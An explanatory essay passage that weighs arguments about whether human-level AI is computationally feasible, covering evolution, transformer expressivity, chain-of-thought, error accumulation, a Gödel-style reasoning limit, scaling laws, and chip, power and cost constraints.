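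Another possibility is that evolution did the hard computing in advance. In 2014 van Rooij and colleagues distinguished two versions of this idea. In the first, evolution stored the right response to every situation, so a person only has to look it up. They consider this very unlikely, because people can understand an unlimited number of sentences and deal with situations that none of their ancestors met. In the second, evolution shaped the capacity itself. This is plausible, but a person still has to exercise the capacity in each situation, so it must be tractable however it came about.

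They add that working out which capacity would best suit a creature's goals and surroundings may itself be intractable, and perhaps not even computable. Exercising a capacity the creature already has is a different problem. The tractable cognition thesis therefore gives a reason to think that a human-like program could run fast, but it doesn't show that anyone could find such a program fast, although evolution did find at least one.

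### The argument from evolution

Even an intractable problem can have easy cases, and producing humans, one species on one planet, may have been one of them. Guerzhoy leaves out this possibility in arguing that if producing creatures like us is intractable, then either P equals NP or evolution was exponentially lucky. Evolution's success in this one case doesn't show that P equals NP, just as solving a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities doesn't show it.

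People have claimed that soap films solve an NP-hard problem by connecting a set of pegs with the shortest possible network, and that proteins solve another by folding. According to van Rooij and colleagues' 2014 article, such claims have always turned out to be unfounded. A soap film settles into a network that no small change would shorten, but a very different network may be shorter. Evolution may likewise have produced a mind that was good enough without solving any hard problem in general.

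The argument works better as a claim about the resources actually needed. Evolution produced human-level minds on one planet in about four billion years, so producing one cannot require more than that, unless evolution was lucky. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that the methods behind abstract reasoning can't be too complicated, since blind mutation found them and fitted them into a skull. A commenter objects that evolution had an "unimaginably vast" amount of computation available in physical systems. The reply is that a few billion years of wasteful trial and error on one planet isn't so vast, and that reproducing it might take supercomputers the size of a planet or even a solar system, running for a few years, but nothing the size of a galaxy.

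That estimate is a guess, and a sceptic could accept it. A process that is feasible on the scale of a planet can still be far beyond any company's budget, so evolution's success sets only a very high upper limit on the cost of AGI. To lower that limit, an optimist has to show that engineers can search more efficiently than evolution did. There is some evidence for this, since people have designed engines and computer chips that evolution never produced, but those are much simpler than minds.

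Unlike Ingenia, evolution also had no existing species to imitate. If it had produced an equally clever species with quite different habits, its members could now be discussing how their minds arose. So evolution's success is evidence that a physical search can find some human-level mind, but much weaker evidence that a learner can reproduce human behaviour from samples.

Leslie Valiant's 2009 theory of evolvability makes the comparison between evolution and learning precise. In the theory, each creature has a rule for responding to situations, and each situation has an ideal response. Mutations change the rule slightly, and selection favours the variants that respond best across the situations the creatures meet. A class of rules is evolvable if this process comes close to the ideal in a polynomial number of generations, with populations of polynomial size.

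Suppose half of all flowers are red and half are scented, independently, and only flowers that are both are good to eat. An insect that eats every flower makes the right choice 25% of the time. A mutant that eats only red flowers is right 75% of the time, and a descendant that also checks for scent is always right. Each step is an advantage, so the rule can evolve by selection. If the edible flowers were instead those with exactly one of the two properties, an insect that checked only colour would be right half the time, no more often than one that ate everything. This second rule is a parity of two properties, few enough that a lucky double mutation could produce it, but Valiant showed that parities in general are not evolvable.

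Valiant also proved that every evolvable class of rules is learnable from examples in polynomial time. So if human cognition evolved in the way the theory describes, a fast learner could have found it too, even if P does not equal NP. But that learner would need examples of the ideal responses that selection rewarded, not just a record of what people actually do. It is also unknown whether the human mind evolved in Valiant's sense, because his definition concerns how the number of generations grows with the size of the problem, which can't be inferred from a single evolutionary history.

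Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues took up the same question in a 2020 paper on how intractability spans the cognitive and evolutionary levels of explanation. Psychologists sometimes explain quick thinking by saying that evolution has fitted people's rules of thumb to their environment. But fitting the rules is also a computational problem, and if it is intractable, as it may be, the explanation has only moved the difficulty from the mind to evolution. This is a good objection to theories on which evolution reliably finds the best possible design, but it doesn't show that evolution could not find a good one.

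But perhaps evolution was lucky. Guerzhoy mentions that a selection effect might explain why an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Suppose the universe contains 10²⁴ planets. If human-level minds evolve on one planet in ten, about 10²³ planets have them, and if they evolve on one in 10²⁰, about 10,000 do. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely evolution was to produce such minds lives on a planet where it did. We may therefore learn little about that likelihood from our own existence, though philosophers disagree about how to reason from this kind of evidence.

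Other animals provide evidence that this selection effect cannot easily explain away. Octopuses and crows solve problems that defeat most animals, and their intelligence evolved largely separately from ours. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had remained as simple as clams. This suggests that considerable intelligence doesn't require extraordinary luck. Neither animal has anything like human language, though, so the last step may still have been rare. Even if it was, engineers can study the minds and brains it produced instead of waiting for the same accident.

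## What a trained model can compute when it answers

Some critics argue that a trained language model can't perform certain human tasks because it does too little computation before answering, so no amount of training could bring it to human level. Van Rooij and colleagues don't need this argument, because they let the engineer choose any class of programs that can do the job. But most companies that want to build AGI train one class of program, the transformer, so a limit on transformers would affect them directly.

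### One pass through a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists go through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, the network compares every token with the tokens before it, adds information from the most relevant ones, and then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs one token, adds it to the text, and goes through all the layers again to produce the next one.

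The amount of work in a pass depends on the length of the text, not on the difficulty of the question. The work also takes few sequential steps, because a computer can process all the tokens in a layer at once and only the layers have to run in order. Fortnow puts the number of layers in leading models at about a hundred. Some long calculations can be rearranged to fit in that many steps. For example, a network can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. But nobody knows a general shortcut like this for running an arbitrary program for a thousand steps.

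Theorists describe this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length n, using a number of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates that is polynomial in n. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The result assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the text grows and each number inside the network has roughly log n bits. If the number of bits is fixed too, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰, so whether a transformer can tell odd from even in one pass at every length depends on how precise its numbers are.

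Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so this bound alone doesn't rule out any tractable problem. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu have proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that a transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence if the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush (2026) calculates in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that for a model with 28 layers, this prompt length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

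Kurtulush also tested three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Writing out the steps raised their scores on two mathematics tests by 54 to 68 percentage points over answering directly. On two multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge, the gain was at most 4.6 points. Direct answers were also less accurate on problems that required more dependent steps. The failures probably reflect what the models had learned to do in one pass rather than a limit set by their number of layers, because one of the mathematics tests requires only two to eight steps per problem and the models had 28 to 64 layers.

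### Counting the steps

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, derive a much broader limit from the fixed amount of work. They estimate that a model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They argue that the model cannot correctly do a task that needs more operations than that. They conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N.

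One of their examples is checking whether a proposed round trip through 20 cities is the shortest. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the model is Llama-3.2-3B, a small model they measured, whose d is 3,072.

| What is counted | Operations |
|---|---|
| The formula N² × d | 3 × 10⁹ |
| What the model performs while reading the prompt | 6 × 10¹² |
| Adding up every possible route | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
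| A faster exact method | 4 × 10⁸ |

The second row differs from the first because the formula N² × d leaves out most of the operations. Sikka and Sikka counted 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt, whereas the formula gives fewer than a million. Their count is close to 17 × 2 × 3.2 billion because the model has about 3.2 billion parameters and performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

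Computing the length of every route takes almost 200,000 times as many operations as the model performs before the first word of its answer, so an immediate "yes" can't be the result of such a check. But programmers have known since 1962 of an exact method that doesn't check every route. For each set of cities and each possible last stop, it records the shortest path that visits exactly those cities and ends at that stop, using the results for smaller sets to find those for larger ones. This takes about 20² × 2²⁰ operations, fewer than even the formula allows. Sikka and Sikka stipulate that the checker may use no bounds or rules of thumb, which restricts the method without showing how hard the task is.

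A transformer still may not be able to carry out the faster method in one pass, because it performs a fixed pattern of multiplications and the method has about twenty stages that must run in order. The obstacle is the order of the steps rather than their number, so the circuit bound is a better argument than the step count.

Sikka and Sikka's other examples have similar problems. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications, but the prompt has to contain all 2n² entries. If N is the length of the prompt, N² is therefore at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. They also say that a model can't work out how many strings of k tokens a vocabulary of n tokens allows, but the answer is nᵏ. Listing the strings does take exponential time, but a model performs another pass for every token it writes, so its work grows with the list. For their proof, they cite the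 time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that a computer can solve more problems given more time, but doesn't show that any of these tasks is among the additional problems.

They conclude that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, cannot reliably check one another's work either, because checking is often harder than the task. That can be true when the claim is that a route is the shortest, but checking that a route is under 500 kilometres takes only twenty additions. People can't compare 60 quadrillion routes either, so an agent that can't may still be at the human level, and it has not hallucinated if it answers "I don't know".

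### Writing out the steps

A model can compute more than a single pass allows by writing a chain of thought, because it runs another pass for each new token, and each pass can use everything written so far. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
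|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a program with about log n bits of working memory can solve |
| About n | At least everything a finite automaton can |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

They proved the result in the last row by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol the machine is reading. It adds up the recorded movements to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates.

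Sikka and Sikka object that each step is still the same limited operation, and that models can't write enough steps for many complex tasks. The first objection fails because many small steps can add up to a large computation, as they do for a person with pencil and paper. The second is a real constraint. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably intractable in practice. Their theorem also proves only that suitable parameters exist. This rebuts the claim that transformers are the wrong kind of program, but training still has to find those parameters, which is the problem the Ingenia Theorem is about.

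Writing out steps can take a lot of computation, as the example of the 20 cities shows. If Llama-3.2-3B wrote one token for each operation of the faster method, it would write about 420 million tokens and perform 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. An ordinary program could add up the length of every possible route in fewer operations. The text would also be hundreds of times longer than the roughly one million tokens that leading models can take in at once. Fortnow notes that a model imitating a Turing machine needs to keep only the machine's latest state, so it can discard the earlier text, but this doesn't reduce the number of steps.

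A model can compute more when it can write and run code. Fortnow observes that neural networks are bad at multiplying large numbers but can write a program that multiplies them. A model that writes and runs a short program for the 20 cities gets an exact answer in seconds. Van Rooij and colleagues credit people with the ability to carry out any computation with the help of pen and paper, so a model should get the same credit for what it computes with a computer, even though the computer runs the program. Code helps less with tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as judging whether an apology is sincere.

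### Errors in long chains

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls to half after 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

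Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum of numbers looked up from a list in the prompt. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not reliably handle more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. A network can add numbers in parallel, so the limit of six doesn't come from the circuit bound, as the researchers acknowledge. They also found that models without reasoning made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and larger models were no better in this respect. Models trained to reason did not have this problem.

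*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could compute MD5, a function that scrambles a message in 64 rounds and has no known shortcut. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy four long numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped. If errors are equally likely at every call, the model got about 99.8% of calls right in the completed runs, or 99.2% if every unfinished run counts as a failure. The success rate fell sharply when the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context.

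Errors need not accumulate if something corrects them along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate call of a small model, which saw only what it needed for that move. It repeated the call until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other.

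Suppose a single call is right 99% of the time, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If voting on each move stops when one answer leads by k votes, the chance that the wrong answer wins is about 1 in 99ᵏ. With a lead of three votes, the whole puzzle succeeds about one time in three, and with a lead of four, about 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰⁰.

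Meyerson and colleagues used this method to solve the full puzzle without an error. But they had defined the steps in advance, and voting works only if the right answer is the most common one and the mistakes are largely independent. Many human tasks are harder to divide into steps, but few of them require a million perfect steps, and people usually notice and fix their mistakes as they go.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

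*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper by Panigrahy and Sharan, proves a limit that extra steps and voting cannot remove. The limit applies to any AI system that is a program, and it depends on three strict definitions.

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
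- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

By the theorem, no system can have all three properties. Panigrahy and Sharan prove this by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the task of deciding whether a program always halts, that is, finishes on every input. They construct a program that takes as its two inputs a program P and a record of the AI system's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, their program runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it stops immediately.

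Assuming the system is accurate, one can prove that the constructed program always halts, because it runs P only if the system has certified P, and an accurate system certifies only programs that halt. But the system can never certify the constructed program. If it did, someone could give the program a copy of itself and the record of that certification, and the program would have to return an output different from its own.

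Without any assumption, the proof establishes only that the program halts if the system is accurate. A person who trusts the system can drop the "if" and conclude that the program halts. Under the definition, this trust may rest on a proof, on tests or on a mistake, so the human's "provably correct solution" is only as reliable as the assumption that the system is accurate. The system could derive the same conditional statement, but it can't drop the "if" without making its own verdict false. A second machine that assumed the first was accurate could reach the same conclusion as the person, so the theorem doesn't distinguish people from machines.

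Engineers can train a new version of the system to handle the troublesome program, but the same construction produces another program that the new version can't handle. A time limit doesn't remove the problem either. For any number of steps T, there is a program that a person who trusts the system can quickly prove will not halt within T steps, while the system must run for nearly T steps before it can give that answer.

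A person who never made a false claim about programs would fail the same test. Suppose Alice is such a person, and her colleagues assume that she is. If her reasoning is a computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, they could in principle use it to construct such a program. They could prove that the program halts, but Alice could not, so by these definitions she doesn't reason at human level. Real people avoid this result only because they make mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is prone to error and don't claim that it is superior to AI. They distinguish their theorem from the argument of Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas that human insight goes beyond any machine.

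An AI system that is occasionally wrong, as people are, can therefore reach human level without contradicting the theorem. How often it must be wrong is a separate question. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns against drawing practical conclusions too quickly from self-referential proofs of this kind, because the cases that force an error may almost never occur.

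## Whether enough computing power can be had

None of the theorems so far establishes how much computing power human-level AI would need. Engineers can measure part of this directly by training language models of different sizes and recording how fast errors fall as the models grow. Critics who start from these measurements argue that the world will run out of chips, electricity or money before anyone trains a machine to human level.

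### What a scaling law says

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to model size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The simplest form is L = A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent.

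With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the computation lowers the loss by only 3.4%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much computation. Researchers at OpenAI published this exponent for computation in 2020, along with exponents of 0.075 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data.

People who say that scaling has hit a wall may mean that the loss will stop falling, that a lower loss no longer makes models more useful, or that nobody can pay for the next reduction. These claims need different evidence. Further reductions in loss could always be possible but cost more than the world economy produces, and a model could become far more useful while its loss hardly changed.

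### Why small exponents look like a wall

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) compare language models with the computer simulations they use in their research. Many simulations rely on the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, much as pollsters do. Its error falls as the square root of the number of samples, a rate scientists already find slow. The table shows how many times more resources each exponent requires.

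| Exponent | Where it applies | To halve the error | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Monte Carlo simulation | 4 | 100 |
| 0.1 | Coveney and Succi's generous figure for language models | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 0.05 | Training computation, in the 2020 fit | about 1 million | 10²⁰ |

In "The wall confronting large language models", Coveney and Succi conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". But they don't claim that the loss has stopped falling. They define a wall as a change in the sign of the scaling exponent, which would mean that more resources made the results worse. They acknowledge that the 2020 measurements show no such change over nearly six powers of ten. They regard the debate about a formal wall as marginal, because the exponents are so small that the necessary improvement would be unaffordable anyway.

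Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are so small. A network learns by turning inputs with a simple, bell-shaped distribution into outputs with a more complicated one. Such output distributions often have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, so averages become accurate only slowly as the sample grows. A sample of a hundred people gives a good estimate of average height, but a single billionaire among them badly distorts an estimate of average wealth. Coveney and Succi add that large data sets contain many accidental correlations because of their size. They offer this as a likely explanation and do not derive the measured exponents from it.

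### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Even a perfect model could not predict every next word with certainty. After "She named her daughter", many continuations are possible, and the text does not determine which one the author chose. Some loss would therefore remain however much computation was used, whereas the simple formula implies that enough computation would reduce the loss to zero.

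In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula that allows for such a floor. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, it gives

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, the sum of 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16 before rounding. Only the last two terms, about 0.25 in total, are reducible. A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average. According to the formula, even a perfect model would give it only about 18%.

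Halving the reducible part of the loss would require a model 7.7 times as large and 11.9 times as much text. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so it would increase about 91-fold, which is a lot but far less than a millionfold. Coveney and Succi's tenfold cut in the total loss is impossible under this formula, however much anyone spends. Other researchers have fitted somewhat different numbers to the same data, and nobody knows the irreducible part exactly because no model's loss has come near it.

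Succi, Coveney and Hansen reply to this objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026). They accept an exponent of about 1/3 for the reducible part of the loss, but point out that the floor accounts for most of a large model's loss, so the total falls very slowly. Their arithmetic is right, since Chinchilla's total loss would fall by only 6% for those 91 times the computation. However, the total is the wrong measure of waste because it includes the floor, which no model can lower. Similarly, no forecaster of coin tosses can expect to be right more than half the time, and that isn't a failure of forecasting.

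The floor also depends on the information the model is given. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives a limit on reliability for every task and divides the shortfall into a part that more context can remove and a part that comes from ambiguity in the task itself. Without context, a model of any size can only guess a stranger's date of birth, but even a small model can answer correctly if the birth certificate is in its prompt.

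### A power law and an exponential cost

Coveney and Succi use "intractable" to mean needing more computing power than is feasible. With an exponent of 0.05, the computing power needed grows as the twentieth power of the improvement in accuracy. A complexity theorist would still call the problem tractable, because growth by a fixed power is polynomial. The Ingenia Theorem is about how the computing power needed grows as situations become longer, with the standard of success kept low. No measured scaling law can confirm or refute the theorem, because scaling laws describe the computing power needed to predict the same kind of text more accurately.

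A power law is easy to confuse with an exponential because it looks exponential if progress is counted in halvings. If one halving takes 91 times the computation, two take about 8,300 times and three about 760,000 times.

One explanation of scaling exponents is closer to the complexity argument. Suppose a learner has to estimate a quantity that depends smoothly on d numbers, each between 0 and 1. It divides the range of possibilities into small cells of side s and fits a straight-line approximation in each. The number of cells, N, is 1/s^d. The error within a cell is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d). To halve the side of each cell, the learner needs four times as many cells if d is 2, and 2¹⁰⁰ times as many if d is 100. If d increased steadily as situations became richer, the computing power needed for a given accuracy would grow exponentially.

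Succi and colleagues take the formula α = 4/d from work by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, and put d at about 100 for language models. They conclude that any data set with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1, and that trying to learn it by scale will therefore fail. But they also describe 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, and a lower bound can't show that an exponent is small. The derivation is about error that disappears as N grows, so its prediction should be compared with the reducible part of the loss. For a d of 100, the formula predicts an exponent of 0.04, but the measured exponent for the reducible loss is about 1/3. Language seems to have structure that a learner can use but that a grid of cells would miss.

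### Whether a lower loss makes a model more useful

To use a scaling law to make a claim about AGI, a critic would have to know how low a model's loss must be for human-level ability. The loss that people achieve at predicting the next token can't serve as that threshold. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at this task than even fairly small language models, which were far below human level at most other things.

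Coveney and Succi admit that the loss is only a "pseudo-metric" of quality. A slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm, and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. They also say their argument leaves out reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. Their main example of diminishing returns is GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model that cost users 15 to 30 times as much as its predecessor, GPT-4o. It wrote better than GPT-4o but was not substantially better at mathematics and science. They contrast it with OpenAI's o3, which owed its abilities to training in reasoning rather than to size. The comparison supports the view that increasing size alone had become poor value for money, but it also shows that companies had found another way to use computation.

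That other way is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. It has changed how companies choose the size of a model. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, estimates that because of reinforcement learning, models may be over-trained by a factor of 100 relative to the Chinchilla recipe. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so such a model would be trained on about 2,000. It has a higher loss than a larger model trained with the same computation, but it takes less computation to run, and reinforcement learning requires running it constantly to produce attempts. If Pope is right, companies no longer aim for the lowest loss they can get from a given amount of training computation.

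Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. In ordinary training, the model learns a little from every token of a 10,000-token text. If it instead writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and learns only whether the final answer was right, it receives at most one bit of information.

Companies can also use more computation when a model answers a question. If a program can check the answers, the model can try many times and keep one that passes, much as the procedure in the proof of the Ingenia Theorem runs its learner repeatedly and keeps the best result. This works well for computer code with good tests. It helps little with a wedding speech, which no program can check, or with a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, since it would need 2.3 million attempts for a 90% chance of success. A company also has to pay for this extra computation on every question, while it pays for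 training only once.

Coveney and Succi mainly care about reliability, which depends on how well calibrated a model is as well as how many mistakes it makes. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) finds that larger models tend to be better calibrated. A user who knows which answers are doubtful can check those and rely on the rest, so better calibration can make a system more reliable even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

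One version of the sceptic's argument survives all this. By the earlier formula for long chains of steps, halving the rate of wrong steps roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. If that rate fell only in proportion to the reducible loss, a model would need 91 times the computation to finish tasks twice as long. But nobody has shown that the error rate falls in proportion to the loss, and the length of software tasks that models can finish has grown much faster than this.

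### The physical limits of chips

Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* gives a formula for the computation in a training run:

computation = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation.

AI models are usually trained on GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. When Meta trained its largest Llama 4 model, each GPU performed 390 trillion operations a second, according to a company statement that the forum writer Vladimir Nesov quotes. At that speed, 100,000 GPUs running for 100 days would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Another halving would take 91 times as many operations, which would require nine million of the same GPUs for 100 days or 100,000 of them for 25 years, so its feasibility depends heavily on the speed of chips.

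In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that chips have almost stopped improving. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware. He says he believes in scaling laws and expects larger models to be better, but his argument is about the cost of that improvement.

Dettmers's argument starts from the fact that a chip has to bring data together before it can calculate with them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for calculation, but the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, so memory takes up more and more of the chip. Processors keep small, fast memories next to the circuits that calculate and larger, slower ones further away. According to Dettmers, a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second,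 but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough to sustain that rate.

He dates the peak in GPU performance per dollar to about 2018. Later gains came from changes that manufacturers can make only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and numbers stored in fewer bits. Chips went from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic, and he thinks going further would improve one thing only by making another worse. He expects improvements in the connections between chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

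For years, GPUs improved exponentially, which offset the exponential cost of scaling. Without those improvements, spending has to rise exponentially. In December 2025, Dettmers estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left, and the longer estimate has another year to run. Companies rarely publish how much computation their leading models required, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the progress in 2026 came from larger training runs.

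Other sources partly support him. Asterisk reports that although the densest chips are still improving, the density available at the best price stopped rising more than a decade ago. In *The Reticle Limit* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Geoff Anderson calculates that the hardware behind one advance marketed as thirtyfold really improved by 47%. At 47% a generation, a 91-fold gain would take nearly twelve generations. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, an older model, assumes that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. It predicts that GPU performance will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second with 32-bit numbers, about 1.5 to 15 times that of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip.

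Dettmers also argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, since a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains, her own and the fetus's. This limit applies to primates but not to data centres, which don't get their energy from food. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that human-level intelligence needs very little power in the right kind of hardware. Dettmers has a stronger argument when he doubts that today's kind of hardware can come close to that efficiency.

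The claim in his title also depends on a demanding definition of AGI. He counts a system as AGI only if it can do everything humans can, including physical work, and he thinks data for training robots are too expensive to collect. A machine that matched people only at work done on a computer would not disprove the claim in his title.

### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, who leads the team at Together AI that writes low-level software for GPUs, answered Dettmers within days. According to the summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20% of the speed their chips can reach, and models often use less than 10% when they answer questions. Fu adds that the models of late 2025 had been trained on old hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to show their effect.

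Meta's figure is consistent with this. If its GPUs were H100s, which peak at about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 390 trillion is 20% utilisation.

But even perfect utilisation would increase training computation only fivefold, which would lower the reducible loss by about 22% with the DeepMind exponents. Perfect utilisation is also out of reach, partly because, as Dettmers argues, processors sit idle while they wait for data. Fu's remaining gain comes from training with 4-bit numbers. Dettmers lists 4-bit arithmetic among the improvements that chip makers have used up, but both can be right, since a chip may offer a feature for years before most training runs use it. Fu has shown that the limit was perhaps ten times further away than Dettmers suggested, but not that there is no limit.

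Moving data between chips also limits the size of training runs. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) simulates runs that no one could yet afford. For a three-month run, it finds that utilisation begins to drop seriously above about 10²⁸ operations and runs beyond about 10³¹ are infeasible with the technology of the time. Larger batches of data or models with fewer layers could raise both figures. The example of 100,000 GPUs uses about a thirtieth of the lower figure, so a 91-fold increase would exceed it.

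### Better methods

Asterisk's formula counts operations, but not how much a model learns from each one. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training a network to a fixed standard of image recognition took 44 times less computation than it had seven years earlier. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At eight months, better methods would give a 91-fold gain in a little over four years, even without better chips or bigger budgets. Across the plausible range, the same gain would take from about three years to nearly eight.

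Past gains may not continue. Dettmers thinks the transformer is already close to physically optimal, and that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones and add little. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* is far more optimistic. It measures progress in effective compute, the computation that older methods would have needed to get the same result, and projects how much further progress can go. The table converts its projections into halvings of the reducible loss, counting one halving for every 91-fold increase in computation.

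| Source of improvement | Gain in effective compute | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of the present kind | 100 times | 1 |
| Chips near Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing a bit can take | 1 million times | 3 |
| Better software | 1 trillion times | 6 |

The software figure is the most important of the three. It is also the least certain, because no one has a physical theory of how efficient learning can be.

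Some of Dettmers's own evidence favours the optimists. He observes that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai came close to the best models with far fewer resources, which would be impossible if ability depended only on computation. In *dlab Open Source Week* (2026), he reports that with AI agents, a year's research now takes weeks, sometimes days. He also rejects the assumption that the future of research belongs to whoever has the most GPUs. Fu agrees with him about agents in the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), saying that they can now help with even the hardest GPU programs. Those programs determine utilisation, so AI systems are helping to remove one of the limits on their own training.

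### Power and money

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, examined whether electricity, chip production, data or delays in moving data would stop training runs from growing before 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by then, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that electricity was the tightest constraint. Such a run would use roughly 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. How much this would lower the loss depends heavily on the formula used. The reducible loss falls to about a quarter with the DeepMind exponents, while the total loss falls by only 37% with the 2020 exponent of 0.05.

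Spending can't grow at this rate for long. If chips and methods stayed the same, a company that paid $1 billion for a training run would pay $91 billion for one that halved the reducible loss, and more than $8 trillion to halve it again. Nesov, writing in 2025 or earlier, expected growth to slow once a single training system cost around $100 billion, because computing power could then grow only as fast as chips improved. For comparison, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, put total investment in scaling AI at about half a trillion dollars, and argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that this money had failed to produce AGI.

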